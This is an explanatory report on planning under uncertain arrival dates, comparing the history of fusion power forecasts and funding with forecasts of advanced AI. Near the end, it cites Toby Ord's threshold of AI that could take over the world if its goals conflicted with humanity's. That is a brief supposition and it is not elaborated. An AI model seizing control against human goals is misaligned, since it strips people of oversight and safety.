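# Policy under uncertain timelines for transformative technologies

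## What does it mean to plan for a technology with no arrival date?

Fusion power and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could both have large effects, but nobody can say with confidence when either will arrive. Governments and firms cannot put off every decision that such a technology might affect, so they have to choose what to build, fund, regulate or postpone in the meantime. Near-term work is the spending, building, research or rule-making that people must decide on before they know the arrival date.

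An electricity company that builds a power plant with a 40-year working life would need decades of sales to recover the cost. If cheap fusion plants enter the market in year 15, they could undercut the plant and leave its owner with debts that the remaining sales do not cover. If the company decides not to build for fear of fusion, and fusion never becomes cheap, it has given up a profitable plant and its customers have gone without the power.

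A government deciding whether to create an AI regulator must allow time for the agency to hire specialists, write rules and learn to test AI systems. Suppose this takes five years. If very capable AI arrives in year three, the agency will not be ready. If it arrives in year thirty, the agency may have spent decades enforcing rules that fit older systems. The government's risk of being unprepared falls mostly in the first five years, unlike the power company's risk, which lasts for 40 years after the decision.

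### One technology, three dates

A technology arrives when it reaches a stated threshold. The threshold has to be stated because one technology can have several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, separates three stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It is then deployed in widely used products or workflows. Finally, it affects society by measurably changing productivity, jobs or national security.

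The scheme also fits fusion. The capability date could be the day a plant first sends more electricity to the grid than it draws. The deployment date could be the year power companies start ordering such plants routinely, and the third date could be when fusion noticeably changes the price of power or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

Sarma and colleagues cite studies showing that productivity gains from electrification in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. Software spreads through existing data centres, while a fusion plant needs a site, a permit and a construction crew.

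Which date matters depends on the decision. The owner of the 40-year plant can ignore a record set in a laboratory, because the plant loses customers only when the technology is deployed in its own market. The AI regulator has to watch capability, because a system that helps users attack computer networks can do harm long before it is widely used. A ministry planning retraining for displaced workers can follow the labour market. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined advanced AI and how much time they believed they had.

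### Timelines, warnings and waiting

A timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. People often reduce it to a single year, which can hide the risks a planner needs to know about. Suppose two advisers both give 2045 as their median estimate. One puts nearly all the probability within five years of that date, while the other gives a 20 per cent chance to the next five years and another 20 per cent to "never". If a regulator founded today needs five years to prepare, it will almost certainly be ready in time on the first adviser's view, but has a 20 per cent chance of being too late on the second's.

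The hazard rate is the chance that the technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. At an illustrative rate of 5 per cent every year, the chance of arrival is about 23 per cent within the five years a regulator might need to prepare, and about 87 per cent within 40 years. The average wait is 20 years. If a decade passes without arrival, the average remaining wait is still 20 years, so a forecaster who keeps repeating "twenty years away" may be consistent. In practice, the rate can change. It rises as engineers clear known obstacles, and it should fall if years of failure suggest that the problem is harder than they thought.

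Lead time is how long a measure takes from decision to effect, which for the regulator is five years. Warning time is how long before the technology's arrival a clear sign of it appears. The government can wait for the sign if it comes six years ahead, but if it comes only two years ahead, the government must start at least three years before the sign appears. Planners can also use a trigger, an observable event that starts a review or a response agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners revisit their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Such a trigger works only if the response can take effect between the event and the technology's arrival.

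The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a costly or irreversible decision until more is known. Fusion will probably give plenty of warning, since anyone can see a power station being built, but the warning is little help to a company that has already built a competing one. Delaying construction by two years could benefit the company if results from an experimental reactor might change its decision, though it would lose two years of sales. A government gains less by waiting to set up an agency, because an agency is easier to shrink or redirect than a power station is to reverse.

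All these examples require someone to supply the numbers. Life insurers have mortality tables, but nothing comparable exists for fusion or advanced AI. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. Even two officials who accept the same forecast may choose differently, because one cares more about security and the other about innovation. Planners in this position often look for a robust measure, one that does acceptably well whether the technology arrives early, late or never. Training civil servants to test AI systems is a plausible candidate, since there are already systems to test.

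### Late fusion and early AI

With fusion, the main concern is late arrival. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy* describes the hope of a safe, abundant source of power without carbon emissions, and until fusion arrives the world has to rely on other sources. Early arrival would hurt the owners of competing plants, and the department lists radioactive waste in structural materials and possible routes to nuclear proliferation among the risks. Still, most people would be glad to have fusion sooner.

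With advanced AI, it is harder to tell whether early or late arrival is the greater concern. As with fusion, people lose benefits by waiting, such as faster medical research. But if advanced AI arrives before developers and governments have working safeguards, the harm could be severe and hard to undo, so early arrival matters more for AI than for fusion. Preparing too soon also has drawbacks, and Sarma and colleagues mention compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and research that nobody pursues. Even so, an AI regulator has more reason to study early arrival, even if it looks unlikely, while an energy planner should worry most about fusion arriving later than a country has counted on.

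### What fusion is

Fusion releases energy by joining two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one, whereas today's nuclear power stations split heavy nuclei. The easiest reaction to achieve combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into helium and a neutron. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) lists three requirements for practical power: heating the fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius, keeping the reaction going until it has released more energy than went in, and converting that energy into a useful form such as electricity. No project has yet met all three.

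At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. Most designs use magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls, commonly in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. The main alternative uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that the reaction finishes before the fuel flies apart.

Announcements of "net energy" usually concern the fuel alone. The gain, written Q, is the fusion energy that comes out divided by the heating energy that reaches the fuel or its target. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, first passed a gain of 1 in December 2022. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it. This figure leaves out the electricity used to power the lasers.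 No tokamak has reached a gain of 1. The European tokamak JET came closest, with 0.67 in 1997. Its runs in 2021 and 2023 reached 0.33 and 0.37, though *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) notes that the operators were not trying for a record gain.

A power station needs a much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu's earlier paper, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), reserves the name "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for when fusion output matches all the power that a machine draws from the grid. Its rule of thumb for practical fusion energy is that the gain multiplied by the efficiency of the equipment should exceed 10. A gain of 4.13 would miss that threshold even if the lasers were perfectly efficient.

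ITER, the giant tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France, shows how wide the difference is. On its own website, ITER gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. An older ITER page, which the critic Krivit (2018), in *Appendix A ITER Power Values*, reproduced, has the figures for the rest of the sum:

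- The site as a whole would draw about 200 megawatts of electricity during a pulse.
- Reactions in the surrounding materials would add about a fifth to the fusion power, making 600 megawatts of heat.
- A steam turbine that turned a third of this heat into electricity would deliver about 200 megawatts.

So with a tenfold gain in the plasma, the site would roughly break even on energy. But ITER will have no turbine, because generating equipment would have raised the cost with little benefit to the experiment. Workers had installed seven of the tokamak's nine main modules by late November 2026, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

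The step after ITER is a demonstration plant, a first fusion plant that delivers electricity and shows that commercial plants are feasible. It does not have to compete with other power sources on price. *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (Dizikes, 2026) describes a method for working out what it would take for fusion to do so.

Private firms hope to get there sooner. The 53 companies that answered an industry survey raised $2.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times the budget of the US government's main fusion science programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of the best known, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, reports that its chief executive described the machine as "about 80% complete"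 in August 2026. SPARC, which the company calls a demonstration machine, is meant to achieve a gain above 1 in the plasma. A later plant, ARC, is meant to generate power, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. A rival, Helion, has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company, worth $15.5 billion, is now hedging on its date, as many earlier fusion projects have done.

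### What advanced AI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society rather than its capabilities. Those effects must be very large, such as doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress, but the exact threshold varies. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and later authors have often required a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI could double the pace of scientific and technological progress without ever accelerating growth tenfold, so a date for "transformative AI" means little until its author names the threshold.

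The leading systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that one of the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As of December 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is also increasingly used to develop AI. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first to be "instrumental in creating itself" when it released the model in February 2026.

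AI systems' abilities remain uneven. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a system might write code as well as an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. One common definition requires a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, so a system could meet it despite some weaknesses. Another requires it to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which allows almost none. Legislators would have to choose a definition before writing a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives."

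## What happened to fusion's timetables?

The main dates that American officials and their advisers set for a fusion demonstration plant were 1998, 2000, 2020 and 2025, and all have passed without one. How much weight to give the next date depends on why. New dates from the same field deserve much less trust if researchers misjudged the physics, but the misses are only weak evidence against their judgement if governments never funded the programme the dates depended on. The United States is the best case for testing these explanations, because its planners published budgets alongside their dates and Congress's spending is on the public record.

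### The five paths of 1976

Arguments about the delay usually go back to the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency then in charge of fusion research. ERDA's fusion staff could not decide how urgently the country needed fusion or how much Congress would spend on it, so they drew up five versions of the programme, called Logics, and estimated when each would deliver a demonstration plant.

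| Logic | How the programme would run | Demonstration plant | Cost from fiscal 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never | None given |
| II | Budgets grow, but new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III (reference) | New projects start once the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Teams attack many problems at once, and money is a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
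| V | The government meets every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster programme would have been cheaper in total. The largest expense was running the laboratories, which would have cost $10.1 billion if the work lasted until 2005 and $8.3 billion if it ended in 1993. Only Logic V, the crash effort, would have cost more overall, because it would have built more machines side by side. The obstacle to going faster was the yearly cost, which under Logic III would have climbed from $410 million in fiscal 1978 to just over $1 billion in 1994 and 1995.

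Under Logic III, three machines would come before the demonstration plant. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981, followed by a larger test reactor in the mid-1980s and, in the early 1990s, an experimental power reactor that made more electricity than it used. Each step depended on good results from the one before.

ERDA's staff described the plan as a management tool that would change as results came in, and Logic III assumed that progress would be adequate. A review planned for 1979 would rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. With Logic III's funding, the planners expected the demonstration plant in 1995 under their optimistic option and in 2005 under their pessimistic one. If the results were poor, the plan set no date for the plant and called for another review in 1982.

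The staff wrote that a faster programme could be riskier, since engineers would commit to the next machine with less evidence from the last. A bigger budget could reduce the risk by paying for overlapping machines, but the staff could not work out the net effect. They added that anyone could promise an earlier date for the same money by demanding fewer proven results at each step.

### A national goal without a budget

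The administration almost immediately rejected the reference path in favour of a slower and cheaper one, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for the Congressional Research Service. In 1976 Congress's atomic energy committee heard that a demonstration plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and authorised extra money. Three years later another committee asked the new Department of Energy to estimate the cost of two schedules. The estimates were $12.1 billion for a plant in 1995 and $11.9 billion for one in 2000, both in 1981 dollars, but the earlier plant would need more than $1 billion a year at peak spending, compared with about $700 million for the later one.

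In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Congress chose the later date and made a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" a national goal, with a smaller engineering device by 1990. The plant had to be large enough for engineers to scale up to commercial size. Congress declared that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and called for raising the budget by 25 per cent in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983 and doubling it within seven years, not counting inflation.

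The Act did not supply that money. It authorised spending only for fiscal 1981, and even that sum had to be provided through the annual appropriations bill, so later Congresses would have to vote for every increase. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980), the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version, which demanded an engineering test facility by 1987, as unrealistically ambitious, but considered the 1990 device reasonable.

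The law promised less than people sometimes remember. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the $20 billion figure appeared only in the original House bill and not in the Act, as the Department of Energy pointed out in 1983. Stephen Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion.

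The department made that correction in its reply to *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO found that the fusion budget had fallen 8 per cent short of the Act's level in fiscal 1982 and 24 per cent short in fiscal 1983, at $466 million instead of $616 million. The department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It now planned to build one machine of intermediate size, choosing the design after 1988, and leave the rest to industry. Industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype that proved fusion's commercial feasibility, but under the new strategy the government would stop before that point.

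The department had also halted a facility for testing how materials withstand the neutrons in a fusion reactor. The department's director of energy research told GAO that this facility could have gathered the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller machine that remained would need between 500 and 2,000 years. A lack of such data does not delay a programme immediately, since nobody needs the materials until a power-producing reactor is being designed, but it limits how soon that reactor can be built, even if the budget later recovers.

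The department blamed the budget for nearly all of this, but a 24 per cent shortfall in one year does not force an agency to abandon a plant that is seventeen years off. Officials had concluded that the budget increases were not coming. The government's goals had also changed, as the Reagan administration held that private companies should bring new energy sources to market.

Congress then changed its mind too, cutting $43 million from a request of $483 million for fiscal 1985. The House appropriations committee said fusion was "somewhat earlier in its development cycle than was predicted" ten years before, and cited the Secretary of Energy's testimony that commercial fusion was still 40 to 50 years away. According to Physics Today's *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (1984), the cut postponed TFTR's attempt to break even by at least two years from the department's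 planned date of 1986.

### The plan for 2020

In March 1990 eight leaders of American fusion research, including Dean, drew up another timetable. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) proposed a demonstration plant for 2020. The country had already spent about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars, and the plan would require another $18 billion. The yearly budget would rise to about $600 million by the mid-1990s and stay there until construction of the plant began.

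Under this plan, the United States would first build the Compact Ignition Tokamak at home to study a plasma that largely heats itself. To save money, it would then pay for only part of a larger machine, ITER, before building the demonstration plant alone. Later that year, a federal advisory committee proposed a somewhat slower schedule, with a demonstration plant in 2025. Rowberg notes that the department adopted that date and kept it until 1995.

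Neither budget materialised. The department cancelled the Compact Ignition Tokamak in the early 1990s. For fiscal 1996, Congress cut the fusion budget to $244 million (about $206 million in 1990 dollars), roughly a third of what the 2020 plan required. TFTR closed in 1997 on Congress's instructions. The United States left ITER in 1998 and rejoined in 2003. Congress also told the department to stop running fusion research to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. By 2004, Dean wrote, the government had no timetable for fusion.

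### Planned and actual budgets

The next table compares the yearly budgets in ERDA's plan with what Congress appropriated. The appropriations come from Rowberg's history and are converted here to 1978 dollars using its price series.

| Fiscal year | Logic III, plant in 1998 ($ million) | Logic II, plant in 2005 ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 322 |
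| 1986 | 794 | 506 | 231 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
| 1994 | 1,030 | 689 | 161 |
| 1998 | 654 | 683 | 99 |
| Total, 1978–98 | about 15,500 | about 10,900 | about 4,500 |

At first Congress gave slightly more than Logic II required, but from 1980 it gave less. Over the 21 years, the programme received 29 per cent of the money Logic III required and about 41 per cent of what Logic II required. That left the country on something like Logic I. ERDA's staff had written that on this path "a practical fusion power system might never be built".

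Supporters of fusion often present these figures in a chart, with the planned budgets far above the actual one. Dean published a version in 2004. The chart shows that the United States never funded the programme that was supposed to deliver a plant in 1998. ERDA forecast that the plant would run by that year if the programme received the planned funding and got good results. Because the money did not come, the lack of a plant in 1998 does not show that the forecast was wrong.

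For the same reason, it cannot show that the forecast was right. The curves for 1990, 1993 and 1998 were estimates by people who hoped to run the programme, and they assumed experimental results that nobody had yet obtained. Even if the chart had been accurate, it covered only a demonstration plant, and companies might still have found fusion too expensive to order.

### Was it the money?

Many fusion researchers blame the delays on underfunding. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion was "funded at a sub-critical level" for much of the period, and that the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems. Rowberg, who had no stake in a fusion laboratory, conceded that with enough money a demonstration plant could possibly have been running on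 the 1976 schedule.

The budgets support this for the American plant. No agency could have built ERDA's series of machines for 29 per cent of the price. TFTR was the only large machine in the series that the United States completed. Congress approved no other major new facility of that kind for the rest of the century, so researchers could not find out whether the later steps were feasible.

But some dates slipped while the budget was growing. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme before ERDA, suggested that it could demonstrate fusion's scientific feasibility by 1980 with adequate funds. The yearly appropriation rose almost sixfold after inflation over those nine years, but the demonstration had not happened by 1980. In 1974, while funding was still rising, the commission moved its date for a demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. These slips look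 more like ordinary technical optimism than the result of underfunding. The commission's defenders can say that even a sixfold rise was too little, but that claim is hard to test because the commission never defined "adequate", so the same could be said of any budget.

TFTR is a better test, because Congress did pay to build it. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half later than ERDA had planned. Budget cuts account for some of the later delay, but they don't explain why the machine closed without breaking even, or why JET, its European counterpart with separate funding, also fell short. In 1990 Baldwin and colleagues reported that JET had reached an "equivalent" gain of about 0.8, the gain researchers calculated it would have had with tritium in the fuel, but with real tritium JET never exceeded 0.67.

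The cost estimates also rose. In 1976, ERDA's staff had allowed $800 million for the experimental power reactor and $1.2 billion for the demonstration plant. By 1990 the estimate for the demonstration plant was $4 billion, or about $2.1 billion in 1978 dollars. ITER, which would not deliver electricity, was estimated to cost $4.9 billion to build, or about $2.7 billion in 1978 dollars. That is more than three times the estimate for the experimental power reactor, which was supposed to supply net power. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that full funding for Logic III would have run out before the demonstration plant was finished.

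The decisions of the US Congress cannot explain why fusion was also delayed in other countries. In 1976 the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years. By 2000 the Japanese and European programmes were considerably larger than the American one. None of the three has built a demonstration plant, though perhaps all of them were underfunded.

### Did anyone need the product?

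A third explanation is that demand for fusion was too weak. Rowberg and Paz-Soldan both observe that fusion budgets rose with the oil crises of the 1970s and fell after oil became cheap again. Alvin Trivelpiece, who directed the department's energy research in 1984, read that year's cut as a warning that the fusion programme "has not adjusted to the realities of the present situation in energy supplies".

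Members of Congress knew that fusion could not relieve a fuel shortage within a few years. They still funded it most generously when fuel was short, and lost interest when fuel was plentiful. A programme like Logic III needs rising budgets for about twenty years. High concern about energy lasted roughly ten years, and the plan's most expensive years came well after that period.

So weak demand is more a cause of the funding shortfall than a competing explanation for the delay. Technical difficulty also affected the budget. According to Rowberg, Congress realised in the 1980s that a commercial plant was at least several decades away, and after that it stopped setting target dates and its financial support declined. Bad technical news lengthened the expected wait, which weakened the case for spending, and lower spending then lengthened the wait further.

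Of the three explanations, lack of money is enough by itself to explain why there was no American plant in 1998, but it doesn't show that full funding would have produced one by then. The earlier slips, the results from TFTR and JET, and the rising cost estimates suggest that a fully funded programme would also have finished late. For such a programme, ERDA's own pessimistic date of 2005 is probably a better guess than 1998, and may still be too early.

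### Has fusion always been thirty years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to check this by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take. They separated estimates for a demonstration plant from those for a commercial one, and concluded that the joke was wrong, "technically speaking". By their calculation, the expected wait for a demonstration plant was 19.3 years three decades ago, 28.3 years two decades ago, 27.8 years one decade ago and 17.8 years at the time of the review.

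Counted from 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, those waits imply plants in about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by almost thirty years between 1992 and 2012, then did not change over the next decade. If that is right, the recent drop in the wait is important, because a wait should shrink by ten years every ten years when a forecast is on schedule.

The evidence for it is thin. The four figures are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the data, and the early part of the curve rests on almost no data. Only one of their estimates for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000. They also fitted straight lines, which show the wait for a demonstration plant shrinking by 2.5 years per decade and the wait for a commercial plant by 4.3 years. (One sentence of the article swaps these two slopes; the figures here follow its regression table.) Neither slope is statistically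 significant. If there were no trend, chance would still produce slopes this large about one time in five or six. Even if the wait for a demonstration plant did shrink by 2.5 years per decade, the expected date would still move back by 7.5 years per decade.

The curves do better on the usual significance tests. They rise to a peak of pessimism in 2006 for demonstration plants and 2001 for commercial ones, and then fall. But these tests assume that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, and many of the entries do not. About a dozen are the joke itself or a variant of it. One author wrote that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy", and the review counts this as a forecast of 50 years. It does the same with a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that writers who repeat the joke probably share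 the sentiment.

Another entry comes from Dean's history of the American programme, which reports the date for a demonstration plant that the advisory committee recommended in 1990, then says that there was no longer any timetable. The review wrongly treats this date as a forecast, made in 2005, of a plant 20 years later.

Official targets form a shorter but cleaner series, and from 1976 to 1996 they roughly fit the joke that fusion is always decades away. A demonstration plant was 22 years away in ERDA's 1976 reference case and about 20 years away in the Act of 1980. In 1990, Baldwin and colleagues put it 30 years away, and the advisory committee put it 35 years away. After the cuts of 1996, there was no official date.

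### ITER's schedule in late 2026

Baldwin and colleagues had based their schedule on ITER operating soon after 2000. During the 1990s the partners could not agree to move beyond the design stage, mostly for financial reasons. The project slipped further after construction began. The 2016 schedule set first plasma for 2025 and deuterium–tritium operation for 2035. In 2024 ITER's managers presented a new baseline, with research operation starting in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039.

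Assembly has gone well since then. Europe's last section of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, was complete and on site by early October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Workers took 24 hours to lower the seventh module between two already in place, with about five centimetres to spare on either side. Luo (2026) reports in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* that all the large components of the machine's core have arrived and that the last two modules should be installed by the second quarter of 2027. Workers will then weld the vessel's sections into a closed ring.

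Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) reports that ITER puts the assembly six months ahead of the 2024 baseline. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the lead was almost six months when the sixth module went in, so the project has kept that lead through a harder lift. The 2024 baseline had postponed deuterium–tritium operation by four years, eight times the current lead. The welding, commissioning and first plasmas are still to come, and good progress in assembly is limited evidence about how they will go.

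### The dates that companies give

Private companies are working to much earlier dates. The American firms Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and TAE Technologies all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). If they succeed, customers will be buying fusion power several years before ITER burns its intended fuel. The British government's planned STEP plant is due by 2040.

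Private companies can be quicker without being reckless because they are attempting something different. They do not need seven partners to agree, and Paz-Soldan points to better superconducting magnets, which did not exist when ITER's engineers settled its design. The companies have also raised almost $10 billion over the past decade. That is large compared with recent public budgets, though Logic III, a single programme, would have cost about $38 billion in 2000 dollars.

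Fusion companies' target dates have been fairly stable so far. In a 2022 industry survey, which Takeda and colleagues cite, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. That target has stayed in the same decade for four years, longer than most earlier fusion targets did. But the deadline has not yet arrived, and Helion has already begun to hedge.

Gibney reports that no team has built a fusion reactor that runs continuously or shown that one could cover its costs. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems published papers on the design of ARC, its planned power plant. The company says the papers "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it consumes if engineers build it as intended. Other researchers replied that such predictions need results from a working machine. SPARC, a machine the company is still building, is meant to provide them.

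## What can forecasts of advanced AI tell a policymaker?

Forecasts of advanced AI are harder to check than forecasts of a fusion plant, where a meter shows whether the plant delivers electricity. No comparable measurement shows whether advanced AI has arrived, so forecasters choose their own thresholds. Their four main methods also measure different things.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

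Expert surveys measure opinion among people who know the technology well but may have no skill at forecasting. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect estimates from many people and reward accuracy through scoring rules or markets. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. But each platform needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. A rule precise enough to apply usually describes something easier than what most people mean by AGI, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Markets on distant events also attract few traders, who would have to wait decades for their winnings, so one rich participant could move the price.

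Another group of models starts from computing power. For the most influential, built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the computing capacity of the human brain as a guide to how much computation a comparable AI would need, then projected when developers would have that much. Cotra's median was about 2050, while analysts who put in newer data get about 2030. The method estimates when the computing power will be available and assumes that it will be enough to produce such an AI.

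Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and how much this affects a forecast depends on how fast computing power grows. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date by only about four years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would shift it by twenty years.

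Trend extrapolation projects past progress forward, without a theory of the brain. In METR's measurements, the length of the software tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That length was nearly five hours in December 2025, and three more doublings at the same rate would bring it to a 40-hour working week by about September 2027. But extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and success on software tasks may not carry over to other work.

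### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

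Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for example the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's points and averaged the distributions. The average reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls. The 2047 date therefore depends on those choices as well as on the answers, and a typical researcher would not necessarily name it.

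The same question had given a date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 in which the date given by a small panel of repeat respondents moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant.

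Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier but still 69 years after the date for every task. These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time economic deployment takes, but the question told respondents to ignore adoption.

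Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents who got the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only because the question mentioned "occupations", or may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. The first survey in the series also found a gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation of labour 122 years away, far later than its date for machines being able to do every task.

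Even the format of the question affects the forecast. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally. Their 2047 estimate is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

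### Does "AGI" name anything definite?

Some AI researchers object to forecasting the arrival of AGI at all, because AI's abilities are so uneven, and so hard to add up across fields, that there is no single threshold to forecast. Sarma and colleagues reply that a strict definition, such as expert performance on every task, remains coherent however uneven progress is. They concede that progress towards it is hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent.

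In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead compares AGI to a cloud that hikers climb into. They cannot say at which step they entered it, but it made sense to plan for poor visibility when they were in the valley, and once they are above the cloud they can all agree that they passed through it. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is similarly useful from a distance and much less useful at the edge, and he considers it already debatable whether today's systems have reached the edge. This is a good defence of planning for AGI, but it does not help an official who has to certify the day it arrived.

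### Why one year is a poor summary

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters of early arrival. Earlier in 2026, Ord presented Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 per cent. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 per cent of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

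Kokotajlo gave advanced AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Ord observes that most people would take a forecast of "four years" to mean between three and five, and would miss the 10 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives within a year and the 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 25 years.

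Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo's threshold concerns ability alone, so the eight-year gap between their medians reflects different definitions as well as different expectations.

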